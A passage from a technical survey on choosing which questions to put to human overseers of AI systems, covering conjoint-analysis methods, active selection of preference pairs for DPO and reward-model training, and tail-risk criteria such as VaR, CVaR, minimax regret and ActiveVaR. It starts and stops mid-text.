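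Small differences in accuracy can still change a decision. The sponsors wanted to know whether Americans would accept screw caps on good wine. With a $10 discount, the predicted market share for screw caps was 44.3% using the pretest-tuned questions and 39.8% using the probabilistic polyhedral questions. The researchers note that this difference could decide whether a launch goes ahead.

### The ellipsoidal method

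*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) replaces the growing collection of regions with a single ellipsoid. It describes the respondent's partworths by a multivariate bell curve, whose most probable values form an ellipsoid. Each answer shifts the ellipsoid and narrows it in the direction of the question, without ruling out any values. The method uses the logistic formula, so it treats a surprising answer as more likely to be an error when one product looks much better than the other. Updating the ellipsoid requires only one-dimensional integrals, however many features there are.

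Their analysis also settles how to trade choice balance against symmetry. Let p be the predicted probability that the respondent chooses the first product, and v the variance of the learner's estimate of how much more it is worth than the second. In a version based on Fisher information, one question multiplies the determinant that the D criterion uses by

1 + p(1 − p)v

Choice balance makes p(1 − p) large, and a cut across the longest axis makes v large. Neither criterion always matters more. For example, a question with even odds and a variance of 1 multiplies the determinant by 1.25, whereas one with 90-to-10 odds and a variance of 4 multiplies it by 1.36.

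Sauré and Vielma tested the method on simulated respondents who chose between two products described by 12 yes-or-no attributes. They also estimated every method's partworths with the same Bayesian procedure, to compare only the questions. For error-prone respondents with varied tastes, estimates from 16 ellipsoidal questions correctly predicted 82% of new choices, compared with 76% for polyhedral questions and 77% for probabilistic polyhedral questions. For accurate respondents with varied tastes, the figures were 87%, 84% and 83%, respectively.

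These tests gave the ellipsoidal method some advantage, because the simulated respondents followed the logistic formula it assumes and, in the main tests, their tastes followed the bell curve it assumes. The method kept most of its lead when the researchers shifted the average tastes away from the curve's center. But they compared it only with other adaptive methods, so the tests don't show how much better it would do than random questions.

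The ellipsoidal method's own estimates were also worse at predicting market shares. For error-prone respondents with varied tastes, the typical error after four questions was 15 percentage points, compared with 6 for the polyhedral method. Yet the ellipsoidal estimates predicted individual choices better. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a market share, so the method that best predicts individual choices may not best predict market shares.

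Other researchers have dealt with errors differently. In 2013, Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair proposed assuming that up to a set fraction of the answers are wrong, without specifying which. Their method did worse than the ellipsoidal method on most measures in Sauré and Vielma's simulations. *Eliciting consumer preferences using robust adaptive choice questionnaires* (2008) tested a machine-learning approach in simulations and with 500 people online, and reported that it beat existing methods in most cases.

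The original method also lacked a proof that its estimate converges on the truth. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, fix this by planning a whole round of cuts at right angles to one another, one for each unknown. They prove that if respondents never make mistakes, every round shrinks the region's diameter by at least a fixed proportion.

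### Nonlinear values and attitudes to risk

All of these methods add up partworths, but the harm from an accident may grow faster than its size. Two recent extensions measure such curves. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues ask people to choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. They divide the curve into straight segments and treat the rise over each segment like a partworth, so the polyhedral method can narrow down all the rises together.

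Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, also measure how people distort probabilities, for instance by giving a small chance of a large loss more weight than its probability warrants. They then calculate how much capital would make a risky position acceptable under the least favorable attitudes that fit the answers. Their method is closer to what an overseer of dangerous systems needs because it concerns large losses and plans for the worst case. So far the evidence for both extensions comes from numerical experiments, not human respondents.

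Curves also require more answers. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) derives an error bound with two parts, one proportional to 1/N and the other to √(N/K), where N is the number of segments and K the number of answers. Halving both parts takes twice as many segments and eight times as many answers.

### What carries over to overseeing AI

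Marketers and overseers both have far more unknowns than answers, and conjoint research shows that a learner can still make useful predictions. The hierarchical Bayes results also give some idea of how much adaptation might help. They are the closest comparison because they pool answers across respondents, as a reward model usually does across overseers. In these results, polyhedral questions reduced the error by 4% to 6% relative to random ones if respondents were accurate, but increased it slightly if they were error-prone. Toubia and colleagues expected polyhedral methods to help most when there are many unknowns, so the gain could be larger with thousands of them, but none of these experiments had nearly that many.

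Searching for the best possible question would also be much harder with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. The ellipsoidal method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per question with 12 attributes, and the size of its optimization problem grows with the square of the number of attributes, so the problem would be over 100,000 times as large. A system that already has a list of candidate comparisons can avoid this search by calculating p(1 − p)v for each one.

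Conjoint analysis differs from choosing questions for overseers more in its goals than in its mathematics. Marketers risk less harm, and they usually want to know what people prefer on average, so they judge a method by its typical error over all partworths, the share of choices it predicts, or its forecast of market shares. A method could score very well on all of these and still misjudge a hazard that appears in one product in a million. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) has a goal closer to an overseer's. It uses the answers to recommend the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the largest amount by which another option could turn out to be better.

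Adding up partworths also implies that enough good features can make up for any bad one. This is reasonable for phones. But if a catastrophe is an error that good performance can't make up for, no finite partworth can represent it exactly, and even an approximation needs one far larger than all the others.

The polyhedral method can handle such a number if its starting region includes it. Suppose one feature of the phone is a hazard that could cost the buyer anything from $0 to $1 million. The hazard would have by far the longest axis, so the method would ask about it first. Each answer only halves the range, so the method would ask 14 questions about the hazard before turning to the camera, which is more than the 12 questions each executive answered.

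If the designer instead assumed that the hazard could cost at most $100, no answers could raise the estimate above that. The probabilistic version, which allows for wrong answers, has the same limit because it gives zero probability to everything outside the starting region. The ellipsoidal method's bell curve never reaches zero, so its estimate could in principle rise above $100, but this would take a very large number of answers if the curve starts out narrow.

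## Selected against random questions in language-model training

Any rule for choosing questions has to do better than choosing them at random. Random choice requires no computation, and it doesn't depend on the learner's estimates of its own uncertainty, which may be wrong. In the conjoint simulations, polyhedral questions did only slightly better than random ones at best when the estimates pooled everyone's answers. The improvement might be even smaller for language models, since pretraining has already taught them much of what people like in a response. Results in recent studies range from needing far fewer labels than random selection to performing worse than it.

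Most of these studies use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. A response's implicit reward is a constant times the log of the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under a frozen reference copy.

### Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap

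*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest result in favor of selection. Thirty openly available models from 12 families answer each prompt. An ensemble of small networks predicts a score for every response, and the spread of the predictions measures the ensemble's uncertainty. A selection rule then picks two responses for a judge to compare, and the ensemble trains on the results before the next batch.

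Their two new rules both look for a pair in which one response is much better than the other:

- *Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS)* draws a plausible set of scores at random from the ensemble's beliefs and takes the response with the highest score. It then draws a second set and takes the response with the lowest.
- *DeltaUCB* gives each response an optimistic score (the estimate plus a multiple of the uncertainty) and a pessimistic score (the estimate minus the same amount). It picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's optimistic score and the other's pessimistic score.

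For example, suppose the estimates are 3 ± 0.5 for response A, 2 ± 2 for B and 0 ± 0.5 for C.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Largest plausible gap | Plausible chance that the first wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 3.5 | 18% to 97% |
| A and C | 3 | 4 | 88% to 98% |
| B and C | 2 | **4.5** | 38% to 99% |

DeltaUCB picks B and C. DRTS would pair A with C most often, but its random draws would sometimes put B at the top or the bottom. An older rule, InfoMax, picks A and B, because that pair has the widest range of plausible chances. A and B are also the pair nearest to a tie.

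Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from the same set of about 60,000 prompts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once as a language model with DPO and once as a reward model. The table gives the gain over the untrained model in percentage points. The first column averages four benchmarks. Differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second are within the noise.

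| Selection rule | Language model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs, using at most one sixth as many pairs. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, one of the four benchmarks, which compares open-ended answers. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match training on a full dataset built without active selection.

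The two older rules that use uncertainty did worse than random selection for the language model. Double Thompson Sampling takes the highest-scoring response from each of two draws, so it often pairs two good responses, and the language model learns little from the difference between them.

DeltaQwen uses no labels. It assumes that a response from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. This produced the best language model under DPO, but it did much worse than random selection for reward models and lost much of its advantage under two other training methods. The judge's answers therefore seem to have added little to DPO training here, and most of the benefit came from the contrast between a strong and a weak response. A pair with a gap of 4 has a 98% predictable answer, so it is among the least informative questions by the measure p(1 − p), but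 it can still be a very good training example.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, by Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), reports a similar result. It ranks prompts by the variance of the predicted preference across pairs of responses. Since these predictions average 50% by symmetry, the variance is highest when the preferred response in every pair is nearly certain. "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the responses to it are similar. A request for help with hacking scores high because it gets both refusals and instructions. Training on the top half of prompts gave Llama 3.1 8B a 36.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, compared with 34.9% for a random half.

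Guo and colleagues also found that training on the top 10% of prompts produced a better model than training on the full dataset (34.3% versus 32.5%). But they did not train on a random 10% for comparison, so this result alone can't show that the ranking was responsible.

### A test that found no advantage

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared choosing response pairs at random with choosing them by a rule, using four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They trained with online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the candidate responses. The rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model's responses are least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 labeled the pairs and judged how often the trained model beat its starting version.

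The rule gave no consistent gain. With GPT-5 as the judge of general instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model won 49.0% of comparisons after training on selected pairs and 54.7% after training on random ones. In tests of harmlessness, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% with selection and 60.9% without it under one judge, but 66.4% with selection and 85.1% without it under another. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without. Oh and colleagues consider this overhead hard to justify, though three minutes of computing might still matter little compared with an expert's time if the rule reduced the number of expert answers needed.

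Selection did seem to prevent some collapses in capability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety-specific reward model called Beaver, its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and stayed level with selected pairs. The standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points. These figures would result if one run lost about 28 points and the other two barely changed.

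However, the protection was unreliable. On general instructions with a weak reward model as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random pairs. The average loss exceeded 9 points in six of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model with random pairs, and in three with selected pairs. With only three runs per combination, that difference could easily be luck.

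### A guarantee that depends on the problem

Zhao and Jun, who favor near-ties, want a high probability of predicting the preferred response correctly in every pair of a given pool. They point out that the D and G criteria depend only on the width of the uncertainty about each pair. If the learner's estimate of A's lead is 3 ± 2, it can already predict that A wins, and further questions about that pair are wasted. An estimate of 0.2 ± 0.5 is more precise but leaves the winner in doubt.

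To measure how hard a problem is, let d be the feature differences for a pair, w the true weights, and M(λ) the average information per question when λ gives each pair's share of the questions. The difficulty is

ρ* = min over λ of the max over d of dᵀM(λ)⁻¹d / (w·d)²

The numerator is the variance that the G criterion uses, and the denominator is the square of the true lead. A pair is hard if its lead is small compared with the uncertainty about that lead. Zhao and Jun prove that their first algorithm needs a number of labels roughly proportional to ρ*, plus the labels needed for an initial estimate. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, so they gave the same number of labels for easy and hard problems.

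They also prove that every method with this guarantee needs at least about 8p(1 − p)ρ* labels, times a factor for the required confidence, where p is the winning probability in the most lopsided pair. If the largest lead is 2, this is 0.84ρ*, so the main term of their bound is close to the best possible. If the largest lead is 5, it is 0.05ρ*, which leaves a 19-fold gap, so a better method might exist.

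The guarantee is far from practical for language models. With 4,096 features, the formula for the initial estimate alone requires more than 400 billion labels. When Zhao and Jun tested this algorithm with 15 features, they replaced that step with 75 labels.

Their second, simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is the half-width of the confidence interval minus the size of the estimated lead. In the example above, this is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the algorithm chooses the second. Suppose there are k separate features, each with its own question, and every lead is 1 except for one small lead ε. A rule based on the G criterion needs a number of labels proportional to k/ε², while this algorithm needs a number proportional to k + 1/ε². With 100 features and a lead of 0.1, that is 10,000 compared with 200, ignoring constants and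 logarithms. Half of the 200 go to the single near-tie, where a mistake does the least harm.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They kept a 2-billion-parameter language model frozen and trained only the weights that turn its features into a score. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four other rules. The D criterion did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

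The resulting reward models also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two other reward models, though some of the differences could be due to chance. In the 15-feature test, uncertainty sampling did much worse than the other rules because it repeatedly selected questions about 40 near-ties that all involved almost the same combination of features.

### Why the results differ

Melikidze and colleagues favor pairs with a large gap between the responses, Zhao and Jun favor near-ties, and both methods beat random choice. These findings are compatible because the answers are used differently. The answer to a near-tie gives a reward model information it couldn't have predicted. DPO trains a model to imitate one response in each pair and avoid the other, so a clear contrast helps even if the winner was obvious in advance. However, large gaps also improved the reward models in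 *ActiveUltraFeedback*, so it isn't simply true that near-ties suit reward models and large gaps suit DPO.

The conflict with Oh and colleagues is harder to explain because their rule also favors large gaps. One likely reason is the pool of candidates. Melikidze and colleagues use thirty models of very different quality, so there are large contrasts that a random pair often misses. Oh and colleagues use one model, whose responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other. The two groups also measure gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues predict them with an ensemble trained on the judge's answers, while Oh and colleagues use the implicit reward. That reward is zero for every response at the start of training because the model and its frozen copy are identical. Later it reflects where training has changed the model most, which may have little to do with quality.

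Even a sensible rule for choosing questions needs a good estimate of uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares actively selected questions with random ones under five methods of estimating uncertainty. The selected questions did clearly better with an ensemble and two other methods, but not with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network. With the paper's own method, they only matched random questions.

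Oh and colleagues suggest that selection can improve little on strong pretrained models. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *CoAct*, but room for improvement on the particular task seems to matter more than the model's general strength. They gave each model 300 labels in each of four rounds. The table shows accuracy before and after, with the best of three uncertainty rules in the last column.

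| Model and task | Before | Random | Best uncertainty rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B, school math | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, school math | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition math | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% |

Selection gained Qwen3-4B almost nothing on school math, where its score was already near the maximum, but more than eight points on physics. Xu and colleagues' own method reached 43.6% on school math with Llama3-8B, but it also trains on the model's own labels and generates extra questions. With both removed, it reached 36.4%, slightly less than the weakest of the three uncertainty rules.

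The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and asked about the pair on which an ensemble of 100 networks disagreed most. For a prompt about a passage's sentiment, this meant comparing "positive" with "neutral" instead of two wordings of "positive."

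But the tenfold saving comes from both selection and frequent updates. The method that needed 200,000 labels collected all of them before updating the language model, while the new one updated both models after every 64 answers and changed the training formula to keep performance from collapsing. A version that made the same updates but chose pairs at random also did much better than the 200,000-label method. The projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is extrapolated from the same curves.

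*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compares selected and random examples more directly, in models that grade each step of a solution. Training on 256,000 selected examples gave consistently better results than training on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million.

### Who answered, and what the studies measured

| Study | Source of the labels | What it measured |
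| --- | --- | --- |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Average benchmark scores |
| Guo and colleagues | A reward model, and UltraFeedback's existing labels | Average win rates |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and versions of GPT-5 | Average win rates and benchmark accuracy |
| Zhao and Jun | People, in an existing dataset | Share of preferences predicted, average quality of chosen responses |
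| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 with the correct answers | Accuracy |
| Asghari and colleagues | A simulator trained on human feedback | Average win rate |

Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues list it among synthetic datasets, in which a model judges the responses. Only Zhao and Jun clearly used people's judgments, and those people had answered before any rule chose a question. No one in the six studies answered a question because a selection rule had picked it, so we can't tell from the results whether people would answer near-ties less reliably than pairs with a large gap.

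None of the studies measured rare, severe failures either. Asghari and colleagues evaluated their models on 1,000 prompts. System A in the first section causes a catastrophe once in 10 million decisions, so it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one in a test of that size. If it did, losing that comparison would lower its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The capability collapses come closest to severe failures, and even those did not show up in win rates. In one example from Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B ended up giving an empty response to all 16 sample prompts while its win rate, measured with Beaver, was above 70%.

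A null result on average win rate is therefore weak evidence about catastrophes. Suppose ten prompts in a million could lead to severe harm, and overseers can answer questions about 10,000 of the million. Random selection would include 0.1 of the ten harmful prompts on average. A rule that found all ten would use a thousandth of the question budget on them, and the average win rate would hardly change.

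A gain in the average also doesn't show that a rule finds dangerous responses. DeltaUCB would show the judge a dangerous response if the ensemble mistakenly scored it as the best of the 30. If the ensemble confidently scored it in the middle, DeltaUCB would never show it, whereas a random pair would include it one time in 15.

Melikidze et al. and Asghari et al. also asked one question about every prompt. They selected only the responses and left the choice of prompts to future work. When there are 100,000 decisions a day and only ten answers, an overseer first has to choose which situations to ask about.

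## Choosing questions by the worst losses they could prevent

An overseer who picks ten situations out of 100,000 has to compare mistakes of very different severity. The usual argument depends on the assumption that all errors are about equally harmful, which makes that comparison unnecessary. Suppose, for example, that a learner is unsure about two rules and could settle either one by asking an overseer a single question. Rule A might concern the tone of a reply, and rule B whether the learner may delete a certain kind of backup.

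| | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of decisions it covers | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the learner has it right | 50% | 95% |
| Cost of each error | 1 | 10,000 |
| Information from asking | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Average loss per decision if the learner has it wrong | 0.2 | 10 |
| Expected loss per decision that asking removes | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last row multiplies the average loss by the chance that the learner is wrong. A learner asks about A if it chooses either the question that gives the most information or the one with a probability nearest 50%, but asking about B would prevent five times as much harm.

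### Value of information

The last row is also each question's value of information. This is the expected loss if the learner acts on what it knows now, minus the expected loss if it acts after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. In the first section, the $10,000 an overseer saved by checking the risky deletion command was the value of information of that check.

By this measure, an answer has value only if it could change what the learner does. In the table, a mistake about B causes a loss of 10,000 in either direction. Suppose instead that the loss is 10,000 for wrongly deleting a backup but only 10 for wrongly keeping one. A learner that is 95% sure deletion is fine should still keep the backup, because the average loss is 9.5 from keeping it and 500 from deleting it. Asking would save only 9.5 per backup, or 0.0095 per decision, so A becomes the better question. Asking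 about a severe hazard is therefore worthwhile mainly when the safe action causes large losses or is unavailable.

### Value at risk, conditional value at risk and regret

Expected loss treats a certain loss of 0.5 and a 5% chance of losing 10 as equally bad. People who want to avoid catastrophes may not, and two measures from finance let them concentrate on the bad outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) at 95% is the loss that the outcome has a 95% chance of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst share of cases. To calculate them for the two rules, one lists everything the learner could have wrong. If the two mistakes are independent, the possibilities are:

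| What the learner has wrong | Probability | Average loss per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rule | 47.5% | 0 |
| Only A | 47.5% | 0.2 |
| Only B | 2.5% | 10 |
| Both rules | 2.5% | 10.2 |

The first two rows add up to exactly 95%, so the VaR at 95% is 0.2. It would still be 0.2 if each error about B cost a million. At 96% it jumps to 10. CVaR over the worst 10% takes in both of the bottom rows and fills the remaining 5% from the row above:

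CVaR = (0.025 × 10.2 + 0.025 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2) / 0.1 = 5.15

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, warn that VaR does not measure how bad outcomes are beyond its cutoff, which is a problem where outcomes can be rare and catastrophic. They also use linear programming to find the policy with the best CVaR quickly, whereas no known method can reliably do the same for VaR on large problems. Their risk measures, like the table above, describe uncertainty about what people want rather than luck in individual decisions. A mistaken rule does damage every time it applies, while luck tends to even out over 100,000 decisions a day.

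Both measures need probabilities, and a learner may have no sound basis for them. Minimax regret does without. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it in three stages:

1. The regret of a policy under a given reward function is how much less it earns than the best policy for that function.
2. The policy's maximum regret is the largest regret it could have under any reward function that fits what the learner knows.
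3. The minimax regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

A policy's maximum regret is the most by which any other policy could beat it, whichever reward function is the true one. Regan and Boutilier use maximum regret to decide which rewards to ask about, since many rewards can remain very uncertain without affecting the choice of policy. They ask questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", which people can answer by choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble.

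The next table compares the criteria for a learner that follows its current guess about each rule. Bold marks the better question.

| Criterion | Before asking | After asking about A | After asking about B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.1** |
| VaR at 95% | 0.2 | **0** | 0.2 |
| VaR at 96% | 10 | 10 | **0.2** |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 5.15 | 5 | **0.2** |
| Maximum regret | 10.2 | 10 | **0.2** |

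Every criterion that counts the loss from being wrong about B favors asking about B. VaR at 95% favors asking about A because it excludes the worst 5% of outcomes, and the chance of being wrong about B is 5%.

### ActiveVaR

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an early algorithm that selects questions by tail risk. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of what a person does. Many reward functions usually fit. If someone puts a vase in the middle of a table, they may want it in the center, above a particular cup, or anywhere on the table. The algorithm, ActiveVaR, looks for the situations where a wrong guess would do the most damage:

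1. Sample many reward functions, drawing those that explain the demonstrations well more often.
2. Find the most probable reward function and compute the best policy for it. This is the learner's current policy.
3. For every state and every sampled reward function, compute how much the current policy would lose compared with the best policy for that function.
4. Sort the losses for each state and read off the VaR at 95%.
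5. Ask the person what to do in the state with the highest VaR, and add the answer to the demonstrations.
6. Repeat until the highest VaR is below a chosen threshold.

The threshold can be a percentage. For example, the learner can stop asking once it is confident that its return will be within 5% of the best possible. Uncertainty sampling has no comparable stopping point, because a probability near 50% doesn't show how large the possible loss is. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, reports that later work on such bounds lets a system determine with high confidence how many demonstrations it needs for a task.

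The older Active Sampling algorithm asks about the situations where the best action is most uncertain. In one small grid, its first two questions were about squares next to a blue area. But a robot starting from those squares had to cross blue whatever it did, so knowing how bad blue was could not improve its route. ActiveVaR asked about one of these squares and then about a yellow area that the robot could avoid.

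Brown and colleagues then tested ActiveVaR on random 8-by-8 grids with 48 features. When the person answered by giving the right action for a state, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than Active Sampling or random questions. In a second test, the robot showed an eight-step path and the person marked the good and bad parts. Another method, ARC, which picks the path with the highest expected information gain, did better per question in this test. But ARC took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

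If human answers are scarcer than computing time, ARC's advantage per question matters more than its slowness, at least on problems small enough for it to finish. But this comparison measured average loss, which isn't what ActiveVaR tries to minimize. The researchers compared ActiveVaR's worst-case loss only with that of random questions, on a grid that had a barrier and let the robot start from any square. Random selection needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR did to bring the worst-case loss close to zero. On the ordinary grids, where almost any question was informative, ActiveVaR's lead over random questions was small.

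ActiveVaR can also miss unlikely disasters because it relies on VaR. If an action would be disastrous under four of 100 sampled reward functions and harmless under the rest, the VaR at 95% is zero, so the algorithm detects no risk to ask about. CVaR would fix this, but only for reward functions that appear in the sample. A reward function with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, unless the learner deliberately draws unlikely ones, as importance sampling does. The third step also requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward function, which is easy on a grid of 64 squares but would mean retraining a language model for each sample.

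### Recommendations with a guaranteed minimum

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* chooses questions to improve the final recommendation, whereas the polyhedral method in the section on conjoint analysis chooses them to shrink the set of possible partworths. For each possible question, the robust method calculates the outcome if it gets the least helpful answer, makes the best recommendation it can, and the true partworths turn out to be the worst that still fit the answers. It asks the question for which this worst-case outcome is best.

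Each simulated user answered ten adaptive questions. Guaranteed utility is scaled so that 0 is the guarantee before any question and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the user. A recommendation's rank is its position in the user's own ordering, where 1 is the best.

| Method | Lowest guaranteed utility | Worst rank | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | **0.91** | **13.9** | 4.3 |
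| Random | 0.54 | 25.4 | 7.1 |
| Polyhedral | 0.25 | 28.4 | 6.7 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.28 | 27.3 | 5.7 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.50 | 19.4 | **4.0** |

The first column favors the robust method because it reports the quantity that method maximizes. The ranks are a fairer test, and they show that the best method on average need not be the best in the worst case. The ellipsoidal method gave slightly better recommendations on average than the robust method, but its worst recommendation ranked five or six places lower. Both polyhedral methods beat random questions on average rank but did worse on worst rank.

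However, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* proves that if the learner can recommend any blend of its options, asking questions never improves the worst-case utility it can guarantee. For example, suppose option 1 is worth u to a user and option 2 is worth 1 − u, where u is between 0 and 1. A half-and-half blend is worth 0.5 whatever u is. If the user says they prefer option 1, u could still be 0.5, so the guarantee stays at 0.5 and the question looks worthless.

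Maximum regret gives a more sensible result. Before the question, the blend could fall short of the better option by as much as 0.5. Afterward, the learner recommends option 1 and has no regret. An AI system that can choose at random among its policies can also blend them. If it plans only for the worst-case expected outcome, it may find no reason to consult anyone.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the worst-case utility version on 193 people recruited online. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for allocating critical-care beds, described by features such as the survival rates of different age groups. There were 25 policies, so blending them wasn't possible. Each participant answered ten questions that the robust method chose and ten random ones, then chose between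 the two policies that the two sets of answers led to.

Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 preferred the policy from the robust questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. The same cautious procedure recommended both policies, so the difference comes from the questions. In this experiment, unlike the language-model studies in the previous section, people answered questions that a selection rule had picked. However, it measured which policy people liked better, not whether either policy avoided a disaster.

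### Counting only differences that change behavior

Choosing questions by information gain also wastes questions on details that don't affect what a system does. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues) replaces information gain with a measure of how similarly two reward functions behave. For each possible question, the method works out what the learner would believe after each answer, draws pairs of reward functions from those beliefs, and averages their similarity. It picks the question with the highest average, even if the remaining reward functions would still have different weights.

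The designer chooses the measure of similarity, such as whether the two functions rank behaviors in the same order or predict the same answers from people. With simulated people whose answers were about 95% correct, the method learned rewards that carried over to new settings up to 85% better than those learned with information gain. In one test, it learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied this to a philosophy forum.

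With an ordinary measure of similarity, this approach could make rare hazards harder to find. Ellis and colleagues criticize information gain for giving full weight to features relevant to only a few behaviors, since those features don't affect most comparisons. Rule B is such a feature. It covers 0.1% of decisions, so two reward functions that disagree only about it would look almost identical. But the method also allows other measures of similarity. A designer could measure the harm from acting on one reward function when the other is true, and the disagreement about B would then dominate the result.

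An earlier rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, which Ellis and colleagues describe, does something like this. It looks for two plausible reward functions that would be costly to confuse, and shows the person the best behavior under each. The score for a pair is

P(1) × P(2) × (loss from acting on 2 if 1 is true + loss from acting on 1 if 2 is true)

For rule A this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.1, and for rule B it gives 0.95 × 0.05 × (10 + 10) = 0.95, so the learner would ask about B. Like ActiveVaR, this method requires knowing the best behavior for any reward function the learner considers, which limits it to fairly simple problems.

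### Which rewards to label

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, ask directly which labels most improve a policy. They start with a record of states and actions in which every reward is missing. They can reveal the rewards in a limited number of states before training a policy on the result. The value of labeling one more state is the improvement in the trained policy:

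value of labeling s = performance with s labeled − performance without it

Finding the best set of states to label by brute force is impractical, because choosing 25 states out of 50 gives about 126 trillion sets to try. Building the set one state at a time, always adding the state that helps most, takes 950 trials and came close to the best set in many of the test environments.

The best sets included states along the best routes and states from which an agent could recover after a slip. Even when few labels were available, they also included traps and other penalty states. Their early inclusion seems encouraging for overseers, but it depends partly on how the learner treats missing rewards. The training method fills in each one with either zero or the lowest possible reward. If it uses zero, an unlabeled trap looks harmless to the learner.

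An overseer couldn't find these sets in the same way, because each trial uses an evaluator that reports the policy's true performance. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that in practice this could mean deploying the policy and seeing how it performs. If the policy's failure were catastrophic, the overseer would have to let the harm happen to learn which question would have prevented it.

They also tested simpler rules that need no evaluator. One labels states at random. The others favor states that appear often in the recorded data or that the current policy visits often. CliffWalk is a grid with a cliff along the edge, and TwoRooms has two rooms with a narrow passage between them. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

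| Environment and share of states labeled | Random | Common in the data | Common under the current policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CliffWalk, 30% | −1,275 | −463 | **−93** |
| CliffWalk, 50% | −1,236 | −166 | **−87** |
| TwoRooms, 30% | **0.5** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TwoRooms, 50% | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the cliff environment, the most useful labels were for states the current policy was about to visit. In the two-room environment, the crucial states rarely appeared in the data, so random selection worked best. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of environment they are in can't tell which rule to use, so these results suggest asking some questions about what the system is doing now and choosing others at random.

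### Guessed costs and far-fetched disasters

All the criteria that favor rule B rely on guesses, here the loss of 10,000 and the 5% chance of being wrong. The next table shows how far each guess could fall, with the other held fixed, before A became the better question.

| Criterion | Lowest cost at which B still wins | Lowest chance of error at which B still wins |
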